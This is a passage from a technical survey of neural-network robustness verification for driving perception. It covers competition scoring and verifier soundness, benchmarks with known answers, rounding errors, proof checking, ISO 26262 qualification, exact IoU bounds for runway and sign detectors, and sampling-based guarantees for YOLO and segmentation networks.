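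SobolBox samples a network's outputs, searches for the most extreme ones and, if none breaks the property, reports that the property holds. Its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the organizers count them as verified unless something contradicts them. In 2026, SobolBox received credit for 115 such answers on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, without a penalty. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, is sound in its main modes but can switch to a statistical method with probabilistic guarantees for larger networks. Readers therefore can't treat every "verified" result as a proof.

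The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they reject a claim that a property holds only if another tool supplies a valid counterexample. A false proof is not penalized if no tool finds a counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers in 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, while the next best, α,β-CROWN, reported 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, or it may have a bug that the benchmark would be unlikely to reveal, because the benchmark's designers had already discarded the images on which a strong attack succeeded. The designers warn that this version may fail to expose unsound verifiers.

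### Tests with known answers

Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark to avoid this problem. Each query starts as a logical formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables, and Manino knows in advance whether it has a satisfying assignment, meaning a choice of values that makes it true. A network with one hidden layer encodes the formula so that a counterexample exists exactly when a satisfying assignment does. Fifty of the 100 formulas have one.

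*SoundnessBench* (2024) takes an approach closer to perception. It trains networks to be wrong at chosen points but robustly correct almost everywhere else, so that ordinary attacks find nothing and the verifier must rely on its proof procedure. The benchmark planted 206 counterexamples in 26 networks and exposed bugs in three established verifiers, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. In the 2025 competition version, every query had a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof was false. The 2026 version has 60 queries, and several tools proved the property in 14 of them.

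| Tool (2026) | SAT ReLU: correct of 100 | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: correct of 60 | SoundnessBench: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 59 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

The organizers penalize missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, and the totals don't separate counterexample errors from false proofs. A tool called Agate collected 955 penalties across the competition, and its developer attributes at least part of the poor result to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. For a safety argument, counterexample errors are much less serious than false proofs. A false proof looks just like a true one, whereas anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once.

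Even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a verifier that makes no false claim on the fifty solvable formulas could still, at 95% confidence, be wrong on up to 5.8% of similar problems. Similar problems here are networks with one hidden layer, without the pooling and binarized layers of the sign classifiers. SoundnessBench has a different weakness, because its planted counterexamples test a tool best when the developers don't know them, but the α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark for the competition.

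### Proofs about real numbers, chips that round

Rounding can make even a verifier without bugs wrong about the network in the car, as Szász and colleagues showed with networks built to exploit rounding errors. Binarized networks are vulnerable even if nobody has tampered with them, because a tiny change in a neuron's input can switch its output between −1 and +1. Suppose that a neuron receives the first section's example sum, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, minus 0.5. The exact result is 0.5, so the neuron outputs +1, but in single precision the result is −0.5 and the neuron outputs −1. A ReLU's output would have changed only from 0.5 to 0. The numbers are exaggerated, but rounding can flip the sign of any sum close enough to zero. The 30 × 30 sign classifier should largely avoid this problem. All its parameters are −1 or +1, so whole-number pixel values lead to whole-number sums, which single precision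 stores exactly at this size. The two more accurate classifiers also contain some real-valued parameters, so their sums are not guaranteed to be exact.

In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples in the competition violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, the number of answers counted as wrong in the main track rose from 62 to 495, of which 437 belonged to SobolBox. However, the tolerance changes the property being checked, so a tool could lose points for a correct proof of the original one. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that works only within a tolerance still earns points but can't be used to mark another tool's proof wrong. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of this kind settles borderline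 cases for every machine.

A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors by rounding each lower bound down and each upper bound up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors. The bounds must also allow for rounding on the vehicle's chip. A simpler safeguard is to require a certified margin larger than the worst rounding error, if the developer can calculate that error.

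### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Another way to deal with bugs is to have the verifier record its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the toy network at (0.2, 0.2), the record would list the two cases from the first section's proof, each with its formula for the margin and its lower bound. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole box, that each formula is right and that the arithmetic is correct. It can use exact fractions, and its checks don't depend on how the verifier chose the split. The search, which is the complicated part, can then run on a graphics processor despite rounding errors, because the checker would reject a faulty record. However, the record grows with the number of cases, which may be enormous for a hard query.

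Ladner and colleagues cite several methods for producing such proofs, including one from the NeuralSAT team, and name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. For now, a developer can run several verifiers and compare their results, though this helps less if the tools share code. SuperSimple, for example, uses the same bound-propagation library as α,β-CROWN, so a bug in that library could cause errors in both. ACT includes a test that takes less computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether any value falls outside the computed bounds, which would prove the bounds wrong.

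None of this helps if the tool misreads the property it is supposed to verify. Until 2026, the competition's format for properties had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. The new version has a formal grammar and a shared parser.

### Qualifying a verifier under ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, already covers software tools that could undermine safety. The developer must assess whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error or let one go unnoticed, and how likely the developer would be to catch the malfunction. These two assessments determine a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1 requires no qualification. At levels 2 and 3, the developer must justify trust in the tool through earlier use, an assessment of its development process, validation tests, or development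 according to a safety standard.

A verifier used as evidence for robustness clearly could let an error go unnoticed, since a false proof might lead developers to stop looking for a real weakness. Without an independent check, the verifier would probably be classified at level 3. Benchmarks with known answers could then serve as validation tests, provided that they resemble the developer's own networks. If a checker examines every proof, there is a good case for classifying the verifier at level 1. The checker would then need to be qualified itself, but it can be a much smaller program.

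Vibecheck shows why an assessor might prefer this route. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It came second in the 2026 competition and received no penalties, but an assessment of how people wrote the code would have little to examine. The competition record of α,β-CROWN is difficult to rely on for a more ordinary reason, which is that qualification applies to the particular version and settings that the developer uses. The α,β-CROWN team publishes the competition version only for reproducing the results and directs users to the main version for everything else.

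## Runway and small road detectors: exact proofs about bounding boxes

The sign classifiers in the previous section received cropped signs. A detector has to find the sign first, which makes a proof much harder. SSD (single-shot detector) and the older YOLO versions start from a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, spread over the image. For each anchor, the network outputs four offsets that move and resize the template, a confidence score, and a score for each class. A decoding step turns the offsets into a box, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) then discards the duplicates.

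A proof has to follow a change in the image through all of these steps. The change can move a box or give a different box the highest score. Most verifiers are built for linear layers and ReLUs, but decoding often involves exponentials, and IoU divides one area by another. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on training more robust detectors, says that formal verification is not yet applicable to large detection models and datasets. The exact proofs in this section concern small detectors and, with one exception, images of a single object. Most come from aviation, where the detector locates the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft.

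### Four ways to get a box wrong

In *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection*, Elboher, Raviv and colleagues (2024) define the errors a detector must avoid. The smallest acceptable IoU, τ, is usually 0.5.

| Error | Condition | Possible result on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Lost box | No output box lies near the object | The vehicle doesn't brake for a pedestrian |
| Shifted box | The best output box has an IoU below τ | The vehicle misjudges where the pedestrian is |
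| Wrong class | The box overlaps enough but has the wrong label | The vehicle treats a pedestrian as a signpost |
| False box | An output box matches no real object | The vehicle brakes for nothing |

Elboher and colleagues count both a lost box and a shifted box as misdetections, because in both cases no output box reaches an IoU of τ with the object. If the image contains one object and the detector outputs exactly one box, a false box is also a misdetection, since the only box is in the wrong place. A proof then has to cover only the overlap and the class. This simplification is convenient for runways, but the one-object assumption can fail for road images, which may contain many pedestrians or none.

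### Bounding the overlap

*Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) presents a method developed at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and later called VerifIoU. (This is Noémie Cohen, not the Cohen of randomized smoothing.) The method tries to prove that the highest-scoring box keeps an IoU of at least τ with the true box throughout S(x). An ordinary verifier first computes an interval for each edge of the predicted box. VerifIoU then finds the lowest IoU that these intervals allow.

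Suppose that the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and that each edge of the predicted box lies within 15 pixels of the true edge. The predicted box is then between 70 and 130 pixels wide, and equally tall. Its overlap with the true box is at least 70 × 70 = 4,900 square pixels, and its area is at most 130 × 130 = 16,900. Plain interval arithmetic combines the two:

IoU ≥ 4,900 / (10,000 + 16,900 − 4,900) = 0.22

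No real box has an IoU this low, because its edges would have to lie both 15 pixels inside the true box and 15 pixels outside it. VerifIoU avoids this contradiction by checking the 16 boxes that have every edge at one end of its interval. The worst box must be among them, because IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position, wherever the other edges are. The lowest IoU is 0.49, for the 70 × 70 box centred inside the true box.

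Cohen and colleagues tested both bounds on 40 synthetic images of approaches to Reykjavík airport, resized to 256 × 256 pixels. When every pixel could vary independently by up to ε = 0.0004, VerifIoU certified 97.2% of the boxes and the plain bound certified 25%. At ε = 0.0008, VerifIoU certified 27.8% and the plain bound none. The toy network output the four coordinates of a single box directly, without anchors. The noise was also tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of one level in an 8-bit image. A camera that stores whole levels can't record so small a change in a single pixel, although averaging during resizing could produce one.

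The box was least stable when the aircraft was far from the runway. A likely reason is that the same error in pixels lowers the IoU more for a small box. A sideways shift of two pixels leaves an IoU of 0.96 if the box is 100 pixels wide, but only 0.67 if it is 10 pixels wide.

A landing system would also need a second network, which finds the runway's corners in a crop around the detected box. Cohen and colleagues combine their results with published ones for such a network by taking the smaller of the two noise limits. All the detector's boxes stayed stable up to a noise level of 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the second network's limit was only 10⁻⁸, so the limit for the pair is 10⁻⁸. Even this is optimistic, because a box can move while its IoU stays above 0.5, which changes the crop the second network receives. The same would happen with a sign classifier.

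### The overlap test as part of the network

Elboher and colleagues instead add layers to the network that compute the area of the overlap, A_I, and the area of the union, A_U. They avoid the division by rewriting IoU > τ as

A_I − τ · A_U > 0.

An existing verifier can treat the left-hand side like a classifier's margin. The verifier used was α,β-CROWN, which can also find counterexamples, whereas VerifIoU's bounds can only prove a property or leave it undecided.

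On 680 queries about handwritten digits placed on a black background, the new encoding settled 423. The best version of VerifIoU in the comparison settled 240. However, 240 of the 423 answers were counterexamples, so the encoding proved only 183 properties, fewer than VerifIoU. It also proved fewer on runways. The reason is probably that each area is a product of two uncertain lengths, for which general-purpose bounds are loose. (The comparison left out the variant of VerifIoU that had done best on runways.)

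One of their detectors was for the road. It located German traffic signs in 64 × 64 images, the same signs as in the previous section. These images are close-ups, so the detector only had to find the outline of a sign that already filled much of the picture. For 100 images and ε = 0.01, the number of counterexamples depended heavily on τ:

| Required IoU (τ) | Images with a counterexample at ε = 0.01 | Images verified at ε = 0.0001 |
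|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 55 |

The detector's mean IoU on unperturbed images was 0.73, so many of its boxes were presumably already near or below 0.7. A developer quoting the first row could truthfully report that the verifier proved all 100 images at the smaller budget, but that result doesn't establish whether an IoU of 0.5 is good enough for the vehicle.

### IoUCert: working with centres and sizes

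*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) extended exact proofs to detectors with anchors, decoding and confidence scores. Bound propagation still gives intervals for the network's outputs, but these outputs are now offsets. In YOLOv2, for example, the width of a box is the anchor's width times eᵒ, scaled to the image, where o is one of the offsets. Each decoding formula depends on one offset and increases with it, so an interval for the offset gives an exact interval for the box's centre or size.

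Suppose the detector in the earlier example places the centre within 10 pixels of the true centre in each direction and makes each side between 90 and 110 pixels long. The centre error can move an edge by up to 10 pixels and the size error by another 5, which gives the intervals of 15 pixels. But the 70 × 70 box that gave the 0.49 bound is impossible, since no side is shorter than 90 pixels. Converting the offsets into separate intervals for the edges loses this information.

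IoUCert keeps it by inverting the decoding. It searches over the positions of the edges but expresses the limits on centre and size as constraints. If the true box runs from 0 to 100, the left edge z₀ and the right edge z₂ must satisfy

80 ≤ z₀ + z₂ ≤ 120 and 90 ≤ z₂ − z₀ ≤ 110,

and the same limits apply to the top and bottom edges. The worst box is now 90 × 90 pixels, with its centre shifted by 10 pixels in both directions. It overlaps the true box in an area of 85 × 85, so its IoU is 7,225 / 10,875 = 0.66. The property holds for τ = 0.5, which neither earlier bound could show.

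IoUCert finds the worst box by checking only a fixed list of candidates. The two constraints enclose a rectangle in the plane of possible pairs (z₀, z₂). Brückner and colleagues prove that IoU can take its extreme values only at 13 points in this plane. These are the rectangle's four corners, up to eight points where its sides meet the lines z₀ = 0 and z₂ = 100, and the point (0, 100), where both edges are exactly right. Combining the 13 horizontal candidates with the 13 vertical ones gives 169 boxes. IoUCert discards any that violate the constraints and takes the lowest and highest IoU among the rest.

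The detector outputs many boxes, and the perturbation may change which one scores highest. IoUCert therefore keeps every box whose highest possible score exceeds the highest guaranteed score. If one box scores between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, either could score highest, so both remain. The verdict is "robust" if all remaining boxes have the right class, a high enough score and an IoU of at least τ under every allowed perturbation. It is "non-robust" if, for instance, none of them can reach an IoU of τ. Otherwise it is "unknown", and the branch-and-bound verifier Venus splits the problem and repeats the check.

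### Results on three detectors

Brückner and colleagues trained an SSD with 11.3 million parameters and YOLOv3 networks with 8.7 million on LARD, a dataset of runway images from Google Earth. They also used a small YOLOv2, trained on everyday photographs, from the verification competition. For each detector they chose 50 images, each with a single object, and required an IoU of at least 0.5. They picked the runway images at random from those the detector got right when unperturbed, so the counts below are not certified accuracy.

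| Detector and input size | Change | Robust at ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | Longest mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 48 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 12 min |
| | Contrast | 49 | 42 | 30 | 14 | 15 min |
| YOLOv2, 52 × 52 | Brightness | 50 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 39 s |
| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 48 | 36 | 36 s |
| YOLOv3, 128 × 128 | Brightness | 50 | 50 | 42 | 40 | 10 min |
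| | Contrast | 50 | 50 | 43 | 40 | 10 min |
| | Motion blur | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7 min |

Almost every image missing from these counts has a counterexample. Only three of about 5,600 queries ran out of time, even counting those with larger budgets and other blur angles. The verifier is therefore no longer the main obstacle for these networks and changes. The sample is still small, and even 48 robust images out of 50 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share as low as 88%.

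The tighter IoU bounds contributed less to this success than the worked example might suggest. When Brückner and colleagues put the VerifIoU bounds into the same program, the SSD brightness queries at ε = 0.1 took 739 seconds on average, compared with 731 for the tighter bounds. Across all 50 images, the tighter bounds reduced the total number of pieces from 2,103 to 2,027. The difference is small because splitting narrows the intervals until either bound is good enough, and most of the running time goes into propagating bounds through the network.

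The large brightness budgets need some caution. At ε = 1.0, a YOLOv3 network with 64 × 64 inputs was still robust on 28 of 50 images. If ε is a fraction of the full pixel range, a real camera would then return a blank white image at one extreme, because its pixels saturate. The perturbation set probably contains pixel values above white, in which the runway remains visible to the network. (A later section explains how verifiers encode brightness and blur.)

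### What made the proofs possible

Brightness, contrast and blur each have a single parameter. As with the two-parameter changes in CCTSDB, this makes the proofs easier, but the proofs do not cover noise that changes each pixel independently.

Detectors normally shrink an image by max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small group. Brückner and colleagues replaced this with average pooling, which speeds up verification because it is linear and so adds no slack to the bounds. On the 64 × 64 YOLOv3 under brightness changes at ε = 0.3, verification succeeded on all 50 images, in a mean of 56 seconds each. With max pooling, it succeeded on 15 and timed out on 33. The substitution lowered mAP only from 86.9% to 86.6%, so a developer could reasonably deploy the average-pooling version, which is the one the proof covers.

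NMS is a more serious omission. IoUCert assumes that the detector outputs only its highest-scoring box, and Brückner and colleagues argue that this loses no generality when there is one object. The assumption is harmless if the deployed detector discards all other boxes, as their SSD does. Otherwise, a detector could place the right box on the runway and a second, lower-scoring box on a nearby road, and the proof would still hold. In a car, that second box might be a false pedestrian detection that causes needless braking.

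### The competition's YOLO benchmark

The small YOLOv2 comes from a competition benchmark of 72 queries, which moved from the extended to the regular track in 2026, as Ladner and colleagues report. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team built the network by replacing the main part of YOLOv2 with a much smaller one. It divides a 52 × 52 image into a 13 × 13 grid and predicts five boxes per cell, or 845 in total.

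A query counts as verified if, under every allowed change, at least one of these boxes still predicts the same object with sufficient confidence. This property applies to the raw outputs, before NMS, and does not set a minimum IoU. Of the four errors, it rules out a lost box, provided that NMS later keeps the right one, but it allows shifted or false boxes. A "verified" result for the same network can therefore mean different things, depending on whether the property comes from the competition or from IoUCert.

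### From runways to pedestrians

The mathematics applies unchanged to roads because the 169 boxes do not depend on what the box contains. Image resolution is a bigger problem. A pedestrian who is 100 pixels tall and 40 wide in a 1920 × 1080 camera image would be about 12 pixels tall and less than 3 wide after resizing to 128 × 128. Distant runways also become too small, and Brückner and colleagues cropped the YOLOv3 images so that the runway measured at least 10 pixels. A vehicle can't crop around a pedestrian it hasn't found, so it would have to process a larger image or many overlapping crops, and the mean time for one small image is already several minutes.

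The threshold would also need to change. A box with the right width but half the right height has an IoU of 0.5, so it satisfies the property in these experiments. A vehicle that estimated distance from the height of the box would place the pedestrian twice as far away as they really are. Cohen and colleagues leave open which threshold a landing system needs and from what distance the detector should be stable. On a road, the answers would depend on speed and braking distance.

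Finally, pedestrians walk in groups, so their boxes can overlap. Suppose two people have equally tall boxes, each 40 pixels wide, with one 14 pixels to the right of the other. Their IoU is 0.48, so NMS with the common threshold of 0.5 keeps both. If one box moves a single pixel towards the other, the IoU rises to 0.51 and NMS deletes the lower-scoring box. The box that moved still has an IoU of 0.95 with its old position, so separate proofs about each person would not reveal the lost detection. Current guarantees for full-size YOLO detectors with NMS come from sampling, which the next section describes.

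## Full-size YOLO detectors: guarantees obtained by sampling

The exact proofs in the previous section covered images of at most 128 × 128 pixels. Current YOLO detectors commonly take colour images of 640 × 640 pixels, or about 1.2 million values. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic bound propagation may need more than 5,000 GB of memory for such a network, about ten times what their server had. They presumably mean linear bounds, since plain intervals take little more memory than running the network. A linear bound on one neuron can have a coefficient for every input value, which takes about 5 MB, so the bounds for a million neurons would take about 5,000 GB.

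Sampling avoids this problem because it only requires running the detector many times. Median smoothing uses the samples to build a more stable detector, with a guarantee against every small change. Liu and colleagues leave the detector as it is, but their guarantee only covers most random changes.

### The median of many noisy copies

Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that averaging a box's position over the copies, the obvious equivalent for detection, gives weak guarantees. Suppose that the left edge of a box can lie anywhere from 0 to 640 and that its average over the noisy copies is 320. With noise of σ = 0.25 and an ℓ2 perturbation budget of ε = 0.36, the bound guarantees only that the average stays between 48 and 592. The interval is this wide even if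 the detector places the edge at exactly 320 in every copy, because the bound uses only the average and the range of possible values.

Chiang and colleagues therefore use the median, which a few extreme values barely affect. Their proof turns the coordinate into a yes-or-no question. Let q be the position for which 92.5% of the noisy copies place the edge at q or to its left. "Is the edge at q or to its left?" has two answers, so the formula for smoothed classifiers applies. If a change of size ε moves the image, the share of yes answers falls from p = 92.5% to no less than

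Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) = Φ(1.44 − 1.44) = 50%.

The detector still places the edge at q or to its left in at least half the copies of the changed image, so the median can't lie to the right of q. The same argument with the 7.5th percentile limits the median on the left. If the edge positions from the middle 85% of the copies are within six pixels of one another, the certified range is at most six pixels wide.

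The exact percentiles are unknown, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies by sorting the values of each coordinate. On average, 1,850 of these values lie at or below the true 92.5th percentile. If more do by chance, the 1,850th value is too low to serve as an upper limit. The number of values at or below the percentile follows a binomial distribution, from which one can calculate a safer rank. For the paper's confidence level of 99.999%, the upper limit is roughly the 1,900th value and the lower limit is roughly the 100th.

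This gives a range for each of the four edges. Checking 16 boxes, as VerifIoU later did, then gives the worst-case IoU. Chiang and colleagues treat the label as a fifth number and certify it only if its upper and lower limits are equal.

### Matching boxes across noisy copies

A median makes sense only if all the values describe the same object. Detectors output a list of boxes whose length and order can change with the noise, so the first box may contain a dog in one noisy copy of the image and a car in the next. Chiang and colleagues sort the boxes by position or by score, either across the whole list or within bins defined by label, by location in a 3 × 3 grid, or by both. Binning by label prevents a dog detected in only some copies from shifting the cars' places in the list. They fill empty places with infinity, so if more than half the copies lack a box at a given place, the median there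 is infinite and the smoothed detector reports no box.

Matching can still fail within a bin. If the detector misses the first of three pedestrians standing close together in one noisy copy, the second pedestrian moves to first place in the list and the third moves to second. This would be common in crowded road scenes.

The smoothed detector also needs a denoiser, a network that removes most of the noise from each copy before YOLO receives it. Without one, the detector performs poorly because its training images had no such noise. Chiang and colleagues tested the method with YOLOv3 on 5,000 images from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and required an IoU of 0.5:

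| Version of YOLOv3 | Average precision | Certified average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.7% | none |
| Smoothed, sorted by score, no bins | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| Smoothed, sorted by location, both kinds of bin | 32.0% | 4.2% |
| The same without the denoiser | 9.5% | 0.4% |

Even the best version loses a third of the original detector's average precision on unperturbed images. The certified 4.2% is a lower bound on average precision under any change of size 0.36. This bound is low partly because certified precision divides the number of certified boxes by the largest number of boxes that could appear under such a change. At a high confidence threshold, the smoothed detector found 20.9% of the objects and had certificates for 11.4%, so more than half of its correct detections were certified. This is better than the 4.2% suggests, but the detector still missed about four in five objects,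 which is too many for a vehicle to rely on it.

An attack on the smoothed detector reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues conclude that their bound is probably loose. The attack may also have been weak, since it estimated each gradient from just five noisy copies.

The ℓ2 budget of 0.36 is also small. Spread evenly over a 640 × 640 image, it changes each pixel value by only about a twelfth of an intensity level. The vehicle would have to run the smoothed detector on the road, which at 2,000 copies per image and ten images per second requires 20,000 network passes per second.

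Later work extended smoothing to other changes. For example, *COMMIT Certifying Robust Supplementary Material* reports certified bounds on detection rate and IoU under rotation.

### Sampling the original detector

Liu and colleagues try to show that an object rarely disappears when random noise changes the image. An object counts as having disappeared if, after NMS, no remaining box has the right class and an IoU of at least τ with the true box.

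The first step estimates the region in which the network's raw outputs lie. Liu and colleagues run the network on 30,000 randomly changed copies of the image and record the largest deviation of each output from its original value. They then draw another 5,000 copies and stretch all the ranges by the smallest single factor that makes them include the new outputs. Suppose one edge moved by up to 2 pixels in the first sample and one score by up to 0.10. If the worst output in the second sample exceeds its range by 5%, the ranges become 2.1 pixels and 0.105.

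The second sample determines only this one factor, so the number of copies it needs doesn't grow with the number of outputs. This matters because the network proposes 25,200 boxes, each with four coordinates and many scores. With 99% confidence, at least 99% of random changes leave the outputs inside the stretched region.

The second step checks NMS for every output in the region, including combinations that never occurred in the samples. An optimization program looks for a box that always has the right class, a high enough score and an IoU of at least τ. NMS may still delete this box if a higher-scoring box overlaps it, so the program also checks that any box that could cause the deletion would itself have an IoU of at least τ. The check would catch the two-pedestrian case from the previous section, in which the box around one person causes NMS to delete the box around the other. It takes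 about five seconds per object.

If the check fails, the program returns an output that violates the property. The network may never produce this output, because the region is larger than the true set of outputs. The third step therefore uses samples to estimate how close the network's outputs can come to it. If the distance is large enough, Liu and colleagues remove a ball around the violating output from the region and repeat the check. One round uses another 2,000 copies, for a total of 37,000, and lowers both the coverage and the confidence of the guarantee from 99% to 98%.

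### Results for YOLOv3 to YOLO11

Liu and colleagues tested eight detectors, from YOLOv3 to YOLO11, on 100 COCO images with 527 objects. Each pixel value changed independently and uniformly by up to ε. To check the certificates, they also ran each detector on a million random changes. The numbers of certified objects below follow from the error rates in the paper, for τ = 0.5:

| Detector | Robust in a million draws, ε = 1/255 | Certified, ε = 1/255 | Robust in a million draws, ε = 2/255 | Certified, ε = 2/255 |
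|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 374 | 360 | 365 | 313 |
| YOLOv5x | 387 | 368 | 372 | 338 |
| YOLOv8x | 385 | 366 | 370 | 333 |
| YOLO11x | 390 | 374 | 379 | 325 |

The method certified most of the objects that passed the larger test of a million draws. Of the 374 objects certified for YOLO11x at the smaller budget, four failed the larger test. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows up to 2% of changes to cause a failure. Over a quarter of all objects failed the larger test, and the detectors probably missed many of these even without added noise.

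Liu and colleagues didn't test larger budgets because a few samples were enough to find failures at those budgets. They also tried the method on 40 images from their own automated vehicles, with budgets of one third and two thirds of a pixel level. Every object certified for YOLO11x passed the check. On ten COCO images, a modified second step certified the absence of false boxes under uniform, Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise, again with no failures in a million draws.

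For a single object, however, a much simpler test supports the same 98% statement. If a detector with its NMS step keeps the object under each of 194 random changes, one can be 98% confident that at most 2% of such changes make it disappear, since 0.98¹⁹⁴ is just under 2%. Liu and colleagues estimate that conventional sampling needs more than 11 million draws, but that figure assumes a simultaneous estimate for all 25,200 candidate boxes. The simple test needs only one yes-or-no result per draw. A million draws without a failure would give 99% confidence that fewer than five changes in a million cause a failure, which is a far stronger claim than the certificate supports.

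The extra work in the three-step method produces more cautious estimates of the lowest IoU, because the region includes outputs that the samples missed. But no theorem bounds the gap between these estimates and the true worst case.

### Two per cent of what?

The 2% is a share of the random changes to one image, not of road frames. A claim about road frames would need a random sample from the operating domain, as with the 50 stop signs, and the 100 COCO photographs are not such a sample.

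The 98% confidence applies to each object separately. If a developer applied the method to 527 objects, it could produce about ten false certificates on average without violating its guarantee.

If a vehicle processed ten frames per second and independent noise made it lose a pedestrian in 2% of them, it would lose the pedestrian for one frame about every five seconds, a gap that a tracker could easily bridge. Noise that persists from frame to frame, such as a fixed pattern in the sensor, could cause a long run of misses instead. (A later section examines which noise distributions are realistic.)

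### Are the certificates unsound?

Brückner and colleagues, who developed IoUCert, write that the method of Liu and colleagues "suffers from unsound robustness certificates, even for small models". They are right if a certificate must prove that no change within ε removes the object. Liu and colleagues don't claim this for YOLO. They bound the probability of failure under an assumed distribution, and say they are concerned with sensor noise rather than attacks. Brückner and colleagues make the criticism in passing and give no example that violates the probabilistic bound.

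Still, the YOLO paper's wording makes the two claims easy to confuse. It defines a disappearance threat as the existence of any harmful change within ε, but its algorithm returns "Safe" after bounding only the share of such changes. Liu and colleagues also describe a deterministic version for small networks and do call it sound, so the two groups directly disagree on that point.

Liu and colleagues compared each estimated lower bound on IoU with the value that a gradient attack reached within the same ε. For τ = 0.5, the mean absolute difference was between 0.42 and 0.53, depending on the detector and budget. The attack values were almost certainly the lower ones, because the lowest IoU in a million random draws differed from them even more, by 0.47 to 0.62, and random noise is very unlikely to do that much more damage than a gradient search. An object with a "certified" IoU of 0.8 might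 therefore have an IoU of only 0.3 under attack, which counts as a disappearance. The certificate could still be correct, because images like the one the attack found may make up far less than 2% of the perturbation set.

Random noise rarely comes close to the worst case because its effects mostly cancel out. Consider a neuron that adds up all 1,228,800 values of a 640 × 640 colour image, each with a weight of +1 or −1. An attacker can change the sum by 1,228,800ε by shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction. If the changes are instead independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the standard deviation of the sum is only 640ε. The worst case is 1,920 times as large, so no realistic number of random draws would find it.

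A sampled guarantee can be useful evidence about sensor noise, but not about a deliberate attack. It also may not cover haze or a dirty lens, which change neighbouring pixels together, unless the developer samples from a distribution that includes such effects.

### Guarantees for every pixel

Some driving systems also use semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, pavement, car and so on. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies sampling to such networks. One of them, BiSeNet, takes 720 × 960 pixel road scenes from the CamVid dataset and gives each pixel a score for each of 12 classes, 8.3 million scores in total. A separate guarantee for each pixel would be of little use, because even a tiny chance of error per pixel would add up to a large one for the whole image.

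Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by reducing each sampled output to one number, the largest deviation of any score from a reference output, relative to that score's normal range. They draw 8,000 random changes, sort the results and take the second largest as the limit. With 99.7% confidence, at least 99.9% of further draws stay within this limit. A pixel counts as robust if its original label keeps the highest score for every output within the limit.

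A simple box around 8.3 million scores can include many combinations the network never produces. Hashemi and colleagues therefore compress the scores and take the set of all weighted averages of 4,000 sampled outputs. They use the 8,000 draws to limit how far a new output can lie from this smaller set. The analysis took about 18 minutes per CamVid image. In one test, they darkened about 41,000 bright pixels, at most to black, and only three in a million new draws fell outside the resulting region.

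They also compared sampling with two smoothing methods, SegCertify and its successor AdaptiveCertify, on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. The table gives the average share of pixels that each method could not certify in 200 images:

| ℓ2 radius | SegCertify | AdaptiveCertify | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 7% | 5% | 0.06% |
| 0.34 | 26% | 15% | 0.07% |
| 0.82 | 39% | 28% | 0.08% |

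Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the sampling figures cover only 99% of uniform random draws, whereas the smoothing figures cover every change within the radius. The draws are also very mild, because a random change of size 0.82 is spread over the 6.3 million values in a Cityscapes image and typically alters each one by less than a tenth of a level.

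## Certified training: the accuracy paid for provable robustness

The verification and sampling methods described so far analyze a finished network. Certified training instead makes the network's robustness easier to prove, but the resulting network makes more mistakes on unperturbed images.

### Why robust networks can still be unprovable

Verifiers can certify few images for an ordinarily trained network, partly because the network isn't robust, as the counterexamples for the sign classifiers showed. Attack-based training corrects much of this weakness. At each step, the developer searches for a harmful change to the image within the budget and trains the network on the changed image. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained a seven-layer network this way on MNIST digits. At ε = 0.1, it withstood a strong set of attacks on 99% of the test images, but a verifier given 1,000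 seconds per image certified none of the first ten.

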